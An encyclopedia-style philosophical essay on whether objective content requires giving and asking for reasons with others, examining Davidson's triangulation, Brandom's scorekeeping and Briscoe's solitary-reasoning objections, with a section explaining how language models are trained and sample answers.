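# Whether representing claims objectively requires giving and asking for reasons with others, in humans and AI systems

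## What it means to represent a claim objectively

A belief, a sentence or a visual perception represents the world as being a certain way. Its content is objective when its correctness depends on how things are rather than on what anyone believes. Most everyday claims, such as that the shop is shut or that the bridge will hold, have objective content. Since the mid-1970s, some philosophers have argued that only creatures who talk to one another, and interpret or assess what the others say, can represent anything objectively. Others think that a single reasoner can do it, or that animals that never reason do it through ordinary eyesight. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new kind of case because they produce fluent sentences and defend them when challenged, but there is no agreement on whether they are claiming anything.

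A small example can separate ideas that people tend to confuse in these disputes. A white swatch of cloth looks red because it lies under a red lamp, and nothing else in view shows that the light is red. Ann looks at it and says, "The swatch is red." She is wrong, but she has not been careless, since the cloth looks to her just as a red one would in daylight.

The sentence, but not the lamp, comes from *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, by the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom points out that we assess any assertion by asking whether the speaker had adequate reason to make it and whether things are as she says. Ann had adequate reason, but the swatch is not the colour she said it was. Brandom's terms are useful whether or not one accepts his theory. By speaking, Ann has undertaken a commitment, which makes her answerable for the claim and its consequences,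 such as that the swatch is not green. She also has an entitlement to that commitment, because she has adequate reason for it, at least until she learns about the lamp. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green".

If a dozen more people come in, look at the swatch, and agree with Ann, everyone in the room believes she is right, but the swatch is still white. Suppose everyone who ever sees the swatch sees it under the lamp, and a fire then destroys it. The swatch was white even though nobody ever believed it was.

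The German logician Gottlob Frege insisted on this point in 1893, against a contemporary, Benno Erdmann, who had equated truth with general agreement among those who judge. Greimann (2015), in *Frege's Performative Argument Against the Relativity of Truth*, quotes his reply: "being true is quite different from being held as true", whether one person does the holding or all of them do. If it is true that Frege was writing in his room on 13 July 1893 while the wind howled outside, it stays true even if everyone later denies it. (Greimann doubts that Erdmann had to disagree. One can swap the notion of truth for a psychological stand-in that does the same work in logic, without holding that agreement makes anything true.)

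Frege contrasted objective claims with judgments of beauty. On his view, if I find a rose beautiful, then it is beautiful for me, and there is no further fact I could have missed. If "red" worked like that, Ann's "It's red" and her friend Ben's "It's white" would not conflict, just as "I'm cold" and "I'm not" don't conflict when two different people say them. So one mark of objective content is that people who say opposite things contradict each other. Frege also argued that someone who thought all truth was relative could not assert anything at all. Greimann calls the main premise of that argument highly doubtful by today's standards, but the point about disagreement does not depend on the argument.

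A claim about what somebody takes to be so can also have objective content. "Ann takes the swatch to be red" is correct if Ann does take it to be red, and Ben's thinking that she does would not make it correct.

### Truth, impartiality and agreement

Objectivity concerns what would make a claim right or wrong, which is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Ann's false claim has content exactly as objective as that of the true claim that the swatch is white. It follows that we cannot infer objectivity from a record of accuracy. Brandom imagines a parrot that produces a perfect "The swatch is red." If the bird were trained to say this only in response to red things, it might be right every time, but on his view it would have claimed nothing, because it does not grasp what would follow from the claim. Others will want to credit the parrot with more, but its accuracy does not settle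 whether they are right.

A claim can have objective content whether or not the person making it is impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats faithfulness to facts, freedom from value commitments and absence of personal bias as separate conceptions of scientific objectivity. Bias is a feature of how someone conducts an inquiry. Suppose Ann, who has no stake in the colour of the cloth, gets it wrong, and a merchant who swears that the swatch is white because he has white cloth to sell is right. Both claims have objective content in the same sense, even though only Ann is impartial.

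Agreement is the most tempting of the three because it is often good evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Objectivity* explains that two people are unlikely to make the same mistake about a thing, since there are countless ways to be wrong about it. That reasoning assumes that their errors have separate sources. The red lamp is a single source of error for everybody in the room, so the thirteenth witness adds almost nothing to the first. Disagreement is more informative here, because if Ben says "white" and Ann says "red", at least one of them is mistaken.

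The same article describes a line of thought, starting from Immanuel Kant, on which agreement may be more than evidence. If we can know things only as they appear to us, then perhaps objective truth is just universal agreement under ideal conditions. Someone who accepts this will want to explain the case of the burnt swatch differently, probably by appealing to what observers would have said in better light.

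Brandom and the American philosopher Donald Davidson think objectivity is social in the sense that only someone who deals with other speakers can make a claim whose correctness those speakers do not settle. Brandom calls it hopeless to define truth as what one could justifiably assert under ideal conditions, and he holds that the claim that the swatch is red could be true even if there had never been rational beings. Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, likewise speaks of a reality independent of his own belief.

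### Objective content and the concept of objectivity

A creature has objective content when its states or claims are right or wrong depending on how things are. A monkey that picks ripe fruit by its colour may well have such states about the fruit. A creature has the concept of objectivity when it grasps the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be. Thinking that the fruit looks ripe but may not be would require a further ability from the monkey. Ann has the concept if she can think that she might be wrong about the swatch.

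Many arguments in this area concern only the concept of objective truth. They also bear on representational content if we add a premise linking the two, as Davidson does. He argues that having any belief requires the concept of objective truth, and that an animal's ability to tell colours, tastes and shapes apart does not show that it has this concept. Without the linking premise, even a proof that only speakers have the concept would show nothing about the content of a monkey's vision. Similarly, an experiment in which an animal or a machine sorts colour swatches correctly provides little evidence about whether it can think of its own sorting as mistaken.

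With this distinction in hand, the main answers are quick to state.

- Davidson and Brandom hold that it takes other speakers, because the contrast between what is so and what someone takes to be so has its place in the practice of interpreting and assessing one another.
- Robert Briscoe (2007), in *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World*, holds that one agent's own reasoning is enough, since a person who rejects her own earlier belief already draws that contrast.
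- Tyler Burge, as the review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents him, holds that perception already represents objectively, before any reasoning, by such means as seeing a surface as keeping its colour when the light changes.

Briscoe and Burge reject different premises of Davidson's argument. Briscoe doesn't dispute that thought requires the concept of objectivity, but denies that having the concept requires conversation. Burge denies that objective representation requires the concept.

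### What "requires" can mean

The claim that objectivity requires giving and asking for reasons with others could be about what objectivity is, where humans get it, or how we avoid mistakes. Evidence for one of these readings may not support the others.

On the constitutive reading, objectivity requires the practice of giving and asking for reasons with others, just as being a co-author requires another author. Briscoe, who borrows that comparison, stresses that Davidson's claim is constitutive and is not about how children develop. Because it is a claim about what must be so, one coherent description of a lone creature with objective content would refute it, even if no such creature exists. Examples of talkative humans with objective content would not establish it, however many there were. Its defenders need an argument that nothing but the practice could provide objectivity, and such an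 argument is hard to find. Davidson argues that communication in language is enough to show command of the concept of objective truth, but admits that he does not know how to show that it is the only way to acquire that concept.

Experiments can bear on the constitutive reading only indirectly. If researchers found an ape that checks and corrects its own mistakes without prompting, it would be a candidate for the lone creature. But the two sides would still disagree about whether it has objective content, or the concept of objectivity, and more data would not settle the disagreement until they shared a criterion.

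On the causal reading, humans acquire objectivity by dealing with others. As developmental evidence, Briscoe cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who found that at around nine to twelve months infants begin to look where adults look and to attend to an object together with someone else. Briscoe thinks it uncontroversial that some such interaction between a child, an adult and an object is psychologically necessary for learning a first language. He also quotes Burge, who accepts that we cannot learn language alone but denies that having a language conceptually requires belonging to a community. These two claims are consistent, because even if children need other people to learn, a creature with a different brain might acquire the same abilities in another way.

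On the epistemic reading, exchanging reasons with others corrects more errors than thinking alone. Ben noticed the lamp on his way in, and when he mentions it, Ann takes her claim back. But she could also have caught the error alone, by carrying the swatch to the window. We could test the reading by comparing the error rates of people who argue with those of people who think alone, giving both groups the same information and time. The result could go either way, and might differ from task to task.

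Ben's correction of Ann does not establish the constitutive reading. Ann might never have discovered her error without Ben, but she had already made it when he walked in, so her claim was answerable to the colour of the cloth before he spoke. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that Ann learned to make claims among other speakers, and that her earlier dealings with them gave her claim its content. That may be right, but the example doesn't show it, so it needs a separate argument.

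### Language models

A language model is an artificial neural network, a computing system whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain its basic operation in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. For example, given "Under the red lamp the white cloth looked", it might put most of the probability on "red". The program adds a token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats until the answer is complete.

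The weights come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights so that it assigns higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of requests with suitable responses. People then rank responses by standards such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and developers use these rankings to make the network produce more of the responses people prefer. Developers also train current models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test.

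Philosophers might worry about training on text and rankings because text records what its writers took to be true, and rankings record what the raters took to be a good answer. If every writer and rater had seen the swatch under the lamp, training on their words and rankings would favour "red", and a model that takes in only text couldn't look at the cloth for itself. But a person who knows the swatch only from other people's reports can still make a claim about it, and the colour of the cloth still makes that claim right or wrong. Millière and Buckner also warn that training a network to predict tokens doesn't show that predicting tokens is all it can do.

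Training complicates the use of a language model as a test case of the lone thinker, because the training text comes from people who argue, object and explain themselves to one another. Other speakers are therefore part of the model's causal history, even when it runs without a user.

The context is everything a model is given before it answers, including the developer's instructions, any documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed after training, so only the context changes within a conversation. The model can use what the user said five minutes ago because the program includes those words in the input again. Each new conversation starts with a new context. If Ben persuades a chatbot that the lamp is red, and Ann then opens a separate conversation with the same chatbot, her context contains nothing Ben said, and his conversation hasn't changed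 the weights. Some products keep notes on a user and add them to the context of later conversations.

Answers vary even when the context is identical, because the program usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives "white" a probability of 0.8 and "red" 0.2 as the answer to a question about the swatch, we should expect about two "red" answers in ten fresh conversations, though nobody has argued for "red" and the context has not changed. Longer answers differ more, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. Developers can reduce the variation by lowering a setting called temperature. At its lowest value, the program always takes the most probable token, and the answers become nearly uniform.

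An experimenter who wants to find out whether a model changes its claims to suit its audience has to ask the same question many times in each context and compare how often each answer comes up. If the model says "white" once to Ann and "red" once to Ben, the difference could be due to chance rather than context.

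## The case that objectivity needs other speakers

Davidson and Brandom take different routes to the conclusion that objectivity needs other speakers. Davidson starts from what it takes to have a belief at all. Brandom starts from what people do when they make claims and hold one another to them. Davidson's argument is the shorter of the two, and Briscoe reduces it to two premises and a conclusion:

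1. A creature has thoughts only if it has the concept of objectivity.
2. A creature has the concept of objectivity only if it communicates in language with at least one other creature.
3. Therefore, a creature has thoughts only if it communicates in language with at least one other creature.

The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, uses an example about surprise to argue that thought requires the concept of objectivity. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty the pocket and find nothing. If a new belief simply replaced the old one, I might be startled, but I would not be surprised. To be surprised, I must notice that my earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson then claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such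 surprises.

Davidson thinks that having one belief requires having many others. He borrows an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak when the cat has gone up a maple. We would naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He also doubts that an animal could believe anything about a tree without many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and that they burn.

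Davidson grants that these considerations don't prove that thought needs language. One can also accept what he says about the coin without generalising from it. If the dog gives up on the oak and tries the maple, it seems to have changed its mind about where the cat is, but it isn't obvious that the dog must also have noticed the change.

### The argument from error

Davidson offers an analogy, not a proof, to support the claim that the concept of objectivity requires communication. A person who could never leave one spot might know the direction of a tree but could not make sense of the question of how far away it was. Someone who can move can measure the tree's direction from each end of a line of known length, then use the two angles and the line's length to calculate the distance. Surveyors call this triangulation. Davidson proposes that two creatures who react to the same object get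 the idea of an objective world in a similar way, with language as the line between them.

The analogy needs the assumption, made explicit in *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011), that a creature has a concept only if its experience gives it some use for that concept. Conversation gives people a use for the concept of error. When Ben calls the swatch white and Ann thinks it is red, she can see him as a mostly reasonable person who is wrong about this one thing. Davidson thinks a creature that never dealt with another speaker's point of view would have nothing to apply the concept of error to.

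Ludwig accepts that conversation gives the concept of objectivity a use, but doubts that only conversation can. He also points out that having a concept depends on what one can do with it, not on one's history. So even if Davidson were right about everything else, a creature might need only the ability to communicate in order to have the concept, even if it had never communicated.

More seriously, the contrasting point of view might not have to come from another speaker. A surveyor working alone can walk to the other end of the line, and a single thinker can likewise consider the same thing at two different times. Or a creature might recognise another animal's mistake without talking to it, as we do when we judge that a dog is barking up the wrong tree. Davidson would deny that the dog has any beliefs, but he can't assume that here, because his argument is supposed to establish that creatures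 without language have none.

### Which cause a thought is about

Davidson also uses triangulation to explain how a thought comes to be about one thing rather than another. He holds that in the simplest cases a thought is about whatever typically causes it. But everything has many causes. We say that a dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell is responding to the bell. But the bell makes the air vibrate, and the air stimulates nerves in the dog's ears. If something else stimulated those nerves in the same way, the dog would salivate just as much. So it seems more accurate to say that the dog is responding to the stimulation of its nerves than to the bell. The same problem arises for a child who learns to say "table" when a table is in view.

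Davidson's solution brings in the child's teacher. The child and the teacher both find tables similar to one another, and the teacher also finds the child's utterances of "table" similar to one another. We can then draw a line from the child towards the cause of her response, and another from the teacher towards the cause of his. The lines meet at the table, not at anybody's nerves, because the child's nerves play no part in causing the teacher's response. Davidson thinks that without a second creature, the question of what the child is responding to would have no answer, not merely one we couldn't find.

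Davidson thinks the child can have a thought only if the lines meet and each of the two people also knows that the other is responding to the same object. He thinks they can know this only by communicating, but they don't need a common language to do so. If you spoke only Sherpa and I spoke only English, we could still come to understand each other.

The same triangle is meant to explain how error is possible. As long as two people respond alike to the same things, each can use the other's responses to work out what the other means. When their responses later differ, each has a reason to think that one of them is wrong. Briscoe's example is an observer who reports a duck where the interpreter can see only a decoy. Davidson's account therefore doesn't treat conformity to what most speakers do as the standard of correctness, whereas Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein does. In *Externalisms*,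 Davidson complains that Kripke doesn't try to explain what particular thoughts are about.

Ludwig doubts that a second creature narrows the causes down enough. He imagines two people who make the same exclamation while watching the news on television. The screen causes both exclamations, but so do the signal, the studio and the events in the news. A second viewer rules out causes that lie between the screen and one person's brain, but not causes further back. Likewise, if two people looking at the swatch under the lamp both say "red", the swatch and the lamp are both common causes of what they say.

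Davidson can answer that people naturally group tables with tables and cloths with cloths, and don't naturally group the remote causes of these things. But this answer relies heavily on our inborn sense of similarity, which a lone creature could also have. Briscoe similarly suggests that natural selection can settle what a single animal is responding to. Roughly, if its ancestors survived because a certain reaction matched the presence of food, the reaction concerns food and not the state of the animal's nerves. Davidson could accept this and still deny that the animal has the concept of objectivity, since telling food from other things doesn't require it. He would then have to rest his conclusion on the argument from error, which he says he cannot complete.

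### Briscoe's objections and a reply

Briscoe's first objection is that Davidson's explanation is circular. When Ben tells Ann that the lamp is red, he intends her to recognise what he means, and she has to recognise it. Both must also be aware that they are attending to the same lamp. So each already has thoughts, including thoughts about the other's thoughts. Briscoe argues that if communication presupposes thought, it can't be what makes thought possible.

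I think Davidson has a good answer to this. Two things can each require the other without either coming first. Two co-authors, for instance, become co-authors together. Davidson similarly thinks that knowledge of the world and of other minds "emerges holistically, and is interpersonal from the start". He also describes triangulation as giving words their content, rather than as helping a person grasp a meaning that was already there. The drawback of this answer is that triangulation can no longer explain how thought arises from something simpler. But Davidson never claimed that it could, and he says that the concept of thought does not reduce to anything else.

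Briscoe's other main objection concerns the interpreter. Davidson held that a sensation can cause a belief, but that only another belief can be a reason for one. This makes it puzzling how Ann's beliefs can be answerable to the cloth, though most people would say she can check her belief about the swatch by looking at it. Briscoe reads triangulation as a division of labour meant to solve this puzzle, in which Ann responds to the cloth and Ben assesses her response by comparing it with his own.

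But if Ann can't compare her beliefs with the world, Ben can't compare his beliefs about her with the world either. Briscoe asks us to suppose that a lone creature has only "schmeliefs", inner states that aren't about anything and so can't be correct or incorrect. If we put another such creature next to it, the newcomer's noises just cause more schmeliefs.

In the introduction to his essays, Davidson regrets having given the impression that perception plays no role in our beliefs about the world. To perceive that it is snowing, he says, is for the snow to cause one, through the senses and in the right way, to believe that it is snowing. If this is right, Ben adds a second causal line from the world, which can cross Ann's at a shared cause. He doesn't need to be better placed than Ann to inspect her beliefs. Objecting that Ben is just another creature like Ann is therefore not enough, because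 a pair can have a feature that neither member has alone.

Briscoe has a further objection that is harder to answer. If Ann's "red" and Ben's "white" are just noises that the cloth causes them to make, the difference between them is no more a mistake than when one person sneezes in a hayfield and another doesn't. If the noises already mean something, Ann is wrong because her claim doesn't fit the cloth, and she would be wrong whether or not Ben disagreed. Davidson can again reply that meaning and disagreement arise together. That describes how thought and communication could depend on each other, but it gives no reason to believe that they must.

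### Brandom's scorekeeping

According to Briscoe, Brandom thinks that Davidson supplied only the form of an argument, which still needs an account of what content is and what it is to assess a claim as correct. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom starts from inference. He treats a claim as something people can give as a reason and ask reasons for. Understanding a claim means knowing in practice what follows from it, what would be evidence for it and what it rules out. Brandom hopes to explain the rest, including what it is for a claim to be about something, by describing how people treat one another when they exchange reasons.

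He compares this exchange to a game in which every player keeps score of what each speaker, themselves included, is committed and entitled to. An assertion changes the score. When Ann says "The swatch is red", she authorises others to use the claim in their own reasoning and becomes responsible for defending it if someone has good reason to challenge her.

Reinikainen, in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity*, sets out the relations between claims that a scorekeeper must track. There are three:

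- **Preserving commitment.** Anyone committed to "The swatch is red" is also committed to "The swatch is coloured", even if the thought has never crossed her mind.
- **Preserving entitlement.** Someone entitled to "The swatch looks red, and the light seems normal" is ordinarily entitled to "The swatch is red". She isn't committed to it, though, and could decline to draw the conclusion without going back on anything she has said.
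- **Incompatibility.** This is the relation between "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green". Brandom also gets a kind of entailment from it. "The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because everything incompatible with its being red is incompatible with its being vermilion.

These relations depend on what else a speaker accepts. Once Ann accepts that the lamp is red, the look of the cloth no longer entitles her to say that the cloth is red.

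Brandom avoids a regress of reasons by treating entitlement as the default. If every claim needed a reason before anyone could make it, and every reason needed a further reason, nobody could begin. Scorekeepers instead take a speaker to be entitled to what she says unless they have some reason not to, such as her commitment to something incompatible with it. Challenges need reasons too. If someone asks Ann "But is it really red?" and can't say why it might not be, they have not yet given her anything to answer.

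A speaker who faces a proper challenge can respond by giving a reason or by deferring to someone else. Suppose Ben tells Cleo by telephone that the swatch is white, and Cleo passes this on to a tailor. If the tailor doubts it, Cleo can refer him to Ben. She has never seen the cloth, but she has inherited Ben's entitlement to the claim, and he now has to defend it.

Briscoe thinks this way of describing language assumes what it is supposed to explain. Brandom wants to explain beliefs that represent the world in terms of commitments and entitlements. But on Briscoe's view, only a creature that already has beliefs and intentions can be committed to anything. A thermostat that turns on the heating in a warm room has malfunctioned without breaking a commitment. Brandom can reply that a creature counts as having commitments because others treat it as having them. Briscoe doubts we could describe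 this treatment without mentioning what those others believe.

### A score for Ann and Ben

In Reinikainen's description of the model, each scorekeeper keeps two sets of "books" on every other speaker. The first lists what the speaker acknowledges, by saying it or by relying on it when she reasons and acts. The second lists what she has committed herself to, whether or not she realises it. The scorekeeper works out the second set by combining what the speaker acknowledges with the facts as the scorekeeper sees them.

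Suppose Ann has said "It's red" and Ben has said "It's white", but Ben hasn't yet mentioned the lamp. Suppose also that Ann doesn't know Ben cut the swatch from his old tablecloth, and Ben doesn't know Ann has chosen it as the sample for her curtains.

| Scorekeeper | What the other acknowledges | What the other is really committed to, as the scorekeeper sees it | What the scorekeeper accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
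| Ben, on Ann | The swatch is red. It is not white. The light is normal. | All of these, and also: the piece of Ben's tablecloth is red. | The swatch is white. The lamp is red. The swatch is a piece of Ben's tablecloth. |
| Ann, on Ben | The swatch is white. It is not red. | All of these, and also: the sample for Ann's curtains is white. | The swatch is red. The light is normal. The swatch is the sample for Ann's curtains. |

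Ben doesn't think the piece of tablecloth is red, but he puts the claim that it is red on Ann's list because it follows from what she said together with something he takes to be a fact. She has committed herself to the claim without knowing it, much as someone who bets on the horse in lane four has bet on the favourite if the favourite is running there. Ann's own list would be different, since she has never heard of the tablecloth.

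The score changes during the conversation. Ann asks Ben why he thinks the cloth is white, and he tells her about the lamp. She has no reason to doubt him, so she treats him as entitled to what he says and accepts it herself. She can no longer rely on how the cloth looks, so she withdraws "The swatch is red". If she then says the cloth is white, she can defer to Ben until she has taken it to the window.

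### Mixing two points of view in one sentence

Suppose Ben reports Ann's mistake to Cleo before he mentions the lamp. If he says, "Ann believes that this white swatch is red," he makes it sound as though Ann accepts a contradiction. It would be better to say, "Ann believes of this white swatch that it is red." This makes clear that Ben is responsible for calling the swatch white and is only attributing to Ann the view that it is red.

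Philosophers call a report of this kind *de re*, Latin for "about the thing". A report in terms the believer would accept, such as "Ann believes that the swatch is red", is *de dicto*, or "about what is said". Brandom insists that these are two ways of reporting a belief, not two kinds of belief. By his rule, if Ann acknowledges, on Ben's score, that *a* is F, Ben can report this as "Ann claims that *a* is F". If Ben accepts that *a* is the same thing as *b*, he can also say "Ann claims of *b* that it is F", whether or not Ann would agree that *a* is *b*. So he can say that Ann claims of the piece of his tablecloth that it is red.

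One of Brandom's courtroom examples shows why it matters who is responsible for which words. A prosecutor says that the defence attorney "believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness". The attorney protests that he believes no such thing. He believes that the man who just testified is trustworthy, and only the prosecutor thinks the man is a liar. The prosecutor could fairly have said that the attorney believes *of* a pathological liar that he is trustworthy.

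Reports of this kind also let people learn from speakers with very different beliefs. Brandom imagines a shaman who says that drinking a liquor made from the bark of a certain tree prevents malaria. A listener who doesn't recognise the tree may be unable to assess this. Once she learns that the liquor is quinine, she can say that the shaman believes of quinine that it prevents malaria, and can use everything she knows about quinine to assess his claim. They may draw very different conclusions from the claim, but she has found something they are both talking about.

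Brandom thinks that words such as "of" and "about", when we use them to describe thought and speech, get their meaning from the practice of using one another's claims as reasons. What follows from a claim depends on what else one accepts, and no two people accept exactly the same things. To use another person's claim as a reason, I have to separate what she is answerable for from what I am adding, and I make that separation explicit when I say what her claim is about. On this view, people talk about representation because they need to reason with people whose beliefs differ from their own.

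Brandom explains talk of truth in the same way. When Ben says that Cleo *knows* the swatch is white, he attributes a commitment to her, takes her to be entitled to it, and accepts the same commitment himself. According to Brandom, taking her claim to be true is only a matter of accepting that commitment. Ben isn't reporting a further property of the claim.

This is a plausible account of what reports such as "She believes of this white swatch that it is red" do for us, but it doesn't show that someone must be able to make or receive such reports to represent a swatch. Brandom argues for this stronger conclusion on the grounds that any statement of a claim's content has to be made from a particular set of background beliefs, so having content already involves the possibility of differing perspectives. His conclusion follows only if those perspectives must belong to different people, and Briscoe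 objects that Brandom never shows that they must.

### Pairs of speakers instead of the community

Even if objectivity depends on other people, Brandom denies that what is correct is generally up to the community. A community can have the last word on some matters, such as which gesture counts as a greeting. If everyone in a village greets people by touching an elbow, that is how one greets people there, and the villagers can't all be wrong about it. But everyone under the red lamp can be wrong about the colour of the swatch. Brandom thinks appealing to what an ideal community would say doesn't help, because no perspective has that kind of privilege. Anyone who claimed to speak for the community would be one more scorekeeper, whose claims others could assess.

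Brandom therefore builds his model from pairs of a speaker and someone keeping score on her. He calls this "I-thou" sociality, in contrast to the "I-we" kind between an individual and a group. Every scorekeeper distinguishes what is correct from what someone merely takes to be correct. Brandom says all perspectives share "the structure, not the content" of this distinction. Ann and Ben, for example, both draw it, but they disagree about whether "The swatch is red" is correct or merely taken to be correct.

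Davidson also works with pairs of speakers, and he requires even less agreement between them, since they may speak different languages. Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, compares Davidson's account to a pirate ship on which each sailor speaks a private version of English, Chinese or Arabic and interprets all the others. Gauker thinks the account misses how much speakers rely on one another for the meanings of their words. When I say "elm", I mean elms even if I can't tell one from a beech, because other people can. If Gauker is right, pairs of interpreters are not enough to explain meaning, though the wider community could still be wrong about trees.

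Brandom's model may also lack the second person that the word "thou" implies. In *An I without a You?*, Wanderer discusses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection that Brandom's scorekeeper is an observer. She assesses what the speaker says, but the speaker need not be addressing her, and she need not answer. Wanderer reports that Brandom accepts this description. Wanderer also points out that *Making It Explicit*, Brandom's main book on the subject, mostly treats acknowledging a commitment as attributing it to oneself. If a person can keep score on herself, and scorekeeping doesn't require conversation, it is less clear why the model needs a second person.

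Brandom wants the correctness of a claim to depend on the things it is about. His proof that a claim's content goes beyond anyone's attitude to it would, if it works, show that the cloth swatch isn't red just because Ann or everybody says so. Reinikainen worries that this still leaves open what does make a claim about the swatch's colour correct, and thinks Brandom can answer that only with a further doctrine, which Brandom defends in later work, that the world itself has a conceptual structure. Brandom could reply that Ben already has an answer, which is that the swatch is white and so Ann is wrong. Ann has an answer too, and there is no neutral standpoint from which a philosopher could give a better one. I find this reply reasonable, but it assumes that what Ben says is about the swatch, which the model was supposed to explain.

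### The argument from recognition

Brandom has another argument that objectivity requires other people, which he takes from Hegel. It starts from two ideas he credits to Kant, that we are responsible for our judgments and that concepts are rules that settle what we have made ourselves responsible for. Nobody forces Ann to claim that the swatch is red, so she binds herself by claiming it.

But suppose Ann could also decide what the claim commits her to. Ben takes the swatch to the window, where it looks white, and Ann says that by "red" she meant "looks red under this lamp". He reminds her she had planned to match it with her red chair, and she says she never meant "match" in that way either. If she is free to do this whenever she likes, nothing could count as going against what she said, so she hasn't committed herself to anything. Brandom concludes that Ann can decide whether to make the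 claim, but not what its content is.

He then gives other people the authority that Ann lacks. By using the word "red", she makes herself answerable to people who can hold her to what it means. She recognises them as entitled to do so, and they recognise her as someone who can bind herself and who can hold them to their words in turn. Hegel calls this mutual recognition. It fits Brandom's wider account of responsibility. As Wanderer explains that account, a person becomes responsible by doing something that entitles others to hold her responsible, whether she knows it or not.

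The argument makes a good case that the content of a claim can't depend on what the speaker decides from moment to moment, but a weaker case that it depends on other people. Ann's settled habits with the word "red" and the colour of the cloth are not up to her from moment to moment either. Giving Ben the authority also raises the same question about him, because he might reinterpret her words as he pleases. Brandom's answer is that Ben is accountable too, to Ann among others, and that nobody has the final say. This would stop any one speaker from changing the rules at will. But to show that a lone thinker could not commit herself to anything, Brandom also needs to show that her own past use of a word could never bind her as other people do.

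## The case that one agent's own reasoning is enough

On Brandom's account, Ben grasps the possibility of error through the gap between the claims he puts on Ann's list and those he accepts himself. Briscoe agrees that this gap matters but denies that it has to be between two people.

In his first example, someone once believed that a mysterious stranger had stolen a pair of silver candlesticks. She has since learned that the stranger was Detective Shade in disguise, and that he stole nothing. She can now say that she once believed of Detective Shade that he stole the candlesticks. This is a *de re* report like the ones Ben makes about Ann. The accusation comes from her earlier self and the name from her present self, and Brandom's rule for such reports works just as well when the reporter and the believer are the same person.

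In Briscoe's other example, a man working in a library thinks that his dog can wait for its walk. Then he remembers finding messes on the carpet before, recognises the thought as wishful, and hurries home. He has considered a claim and declined to accept it without consulting anybody.

Briscoe takes these examples to show that the distinction has familiar uses in intrapersonal reasoning, or reasoning within one agent. They don't show that a creature who had never met another speaker could reason this way, since both characters are presumably adults who have been talking since childhood. But if Brandom wants to say that the intrapersonal uses derive from the interpersonal ones, he has to argue for it, and Briscoe finds no such argument in *Making It Explicit*.

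Briscoe also uses the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge to argue for his own view. If you ask a woman whether she believes there will be a third world war, she will think about armies and treaties, not about her own mind. She would consider the same evidence if you asked her whether there will be a war. The two questions are still different, because she may believe that war is coming and be wrong. Briscoe argues that a rational person recognises this, even if she never puts it into words. An interpreter who explains her actions by her reasons has to assume that she is rational in this sense. Briscoe concludes that interpretation can't be the source of the distinction between what she believes and what is true, because the interpreter relies on her already drawing it.

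Briscoe concludes that the concept of objectivity is "independently integral" to solitary reasoning, but his argument supports "integral" better than "independently". A person can count her savings alone, but she needs to know what each coin is worth, and the coins are worth something only because other people accept them. Brandom could say that solitary reasoning depends on other people in a similar way. He would then need to explain what other people contribute to it, which a description of how Ben keeps score on Ann doesn't do.

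### Three ways of keeping track of oneself

If one agent's reasoning is enough, we should be able to say what the agent has to do. Briscoe's examples suggest that the agent has to keep track of her judgements over time and under suppositions. We can add that the agent has to work out how things would appear from other viewpoints, though Briscoe gives no example of this.

Keeping track over time takes more than noticing that one's opinion has changed. Suppose Ann judges the swatch red on Monday and white on Tuesday. If she thinks somebody bleached it overnight, she can stand by both judgements. To mark Monday's judgement as false, she has to say that the swatch was already white on Monday. The detective story includes this kind of correction, since the stranger hadn't stolen the candlesticks even when the speaker believed he had.

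Briscoe doesn't say whether the belief about the stranger was reasonable. If Ann can also ask whether she had adequate reason for her judgement on Monday, she can ask herself both of Brandom's questions about assertions. She can then tell a careless guess from a mistake that anyone in her position would have made.

Reasoning under a supposition goes somewhat beyond the dog example, in which the man drops a thought once he finds evidence against it. Ann can reason from a claim while still rejecting it. She thinks the light is normal, but she can ask what she would see if the lamp were red and the cloth white. The cloth would look red, as it does now. So she can discover that she might be wrong about the cloth's color before she has any evidence that she is. She could not learn this about a belief she still holds by looking back at old mistakes.

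Brandom supplies some of what this extension needs. In *Recollections of Idealism*, Brandom credits Kant with the point that we can use a claim without endorsing it. Someone who says "If the lamp is red, the cloth may be white" has not claimed that the lamp is red. Brandom then argues that anyone who can tell what follows from ordinary claims, and what they rule out, already has all the abilities needed to use "if". That argument does not require a second speaker.

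But supposing something isn't believing it, so supposing something false isn't in itself a mistake. A creature that could only suppose claims and decline to accept them would distinguish the claims it accepts from those it doesn't. To have a notion of error, it must also be able to treat a claim it accepted as one it should have declined.

The third ability is to work out how the swatch would look from elsewhere or in other light. If it is white, it will look white at the window and green under a green lamp. If it is red, it will look red at the window and nearly black under a green lamp. Under the red lamp it looks red either way, which is why Ann can't tell which colour it is from where she is sitting. When she reasons like this, she treats the swatch as having one colour that explains many different looks. She can do this without imagining another person at the window or what that person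 would think.

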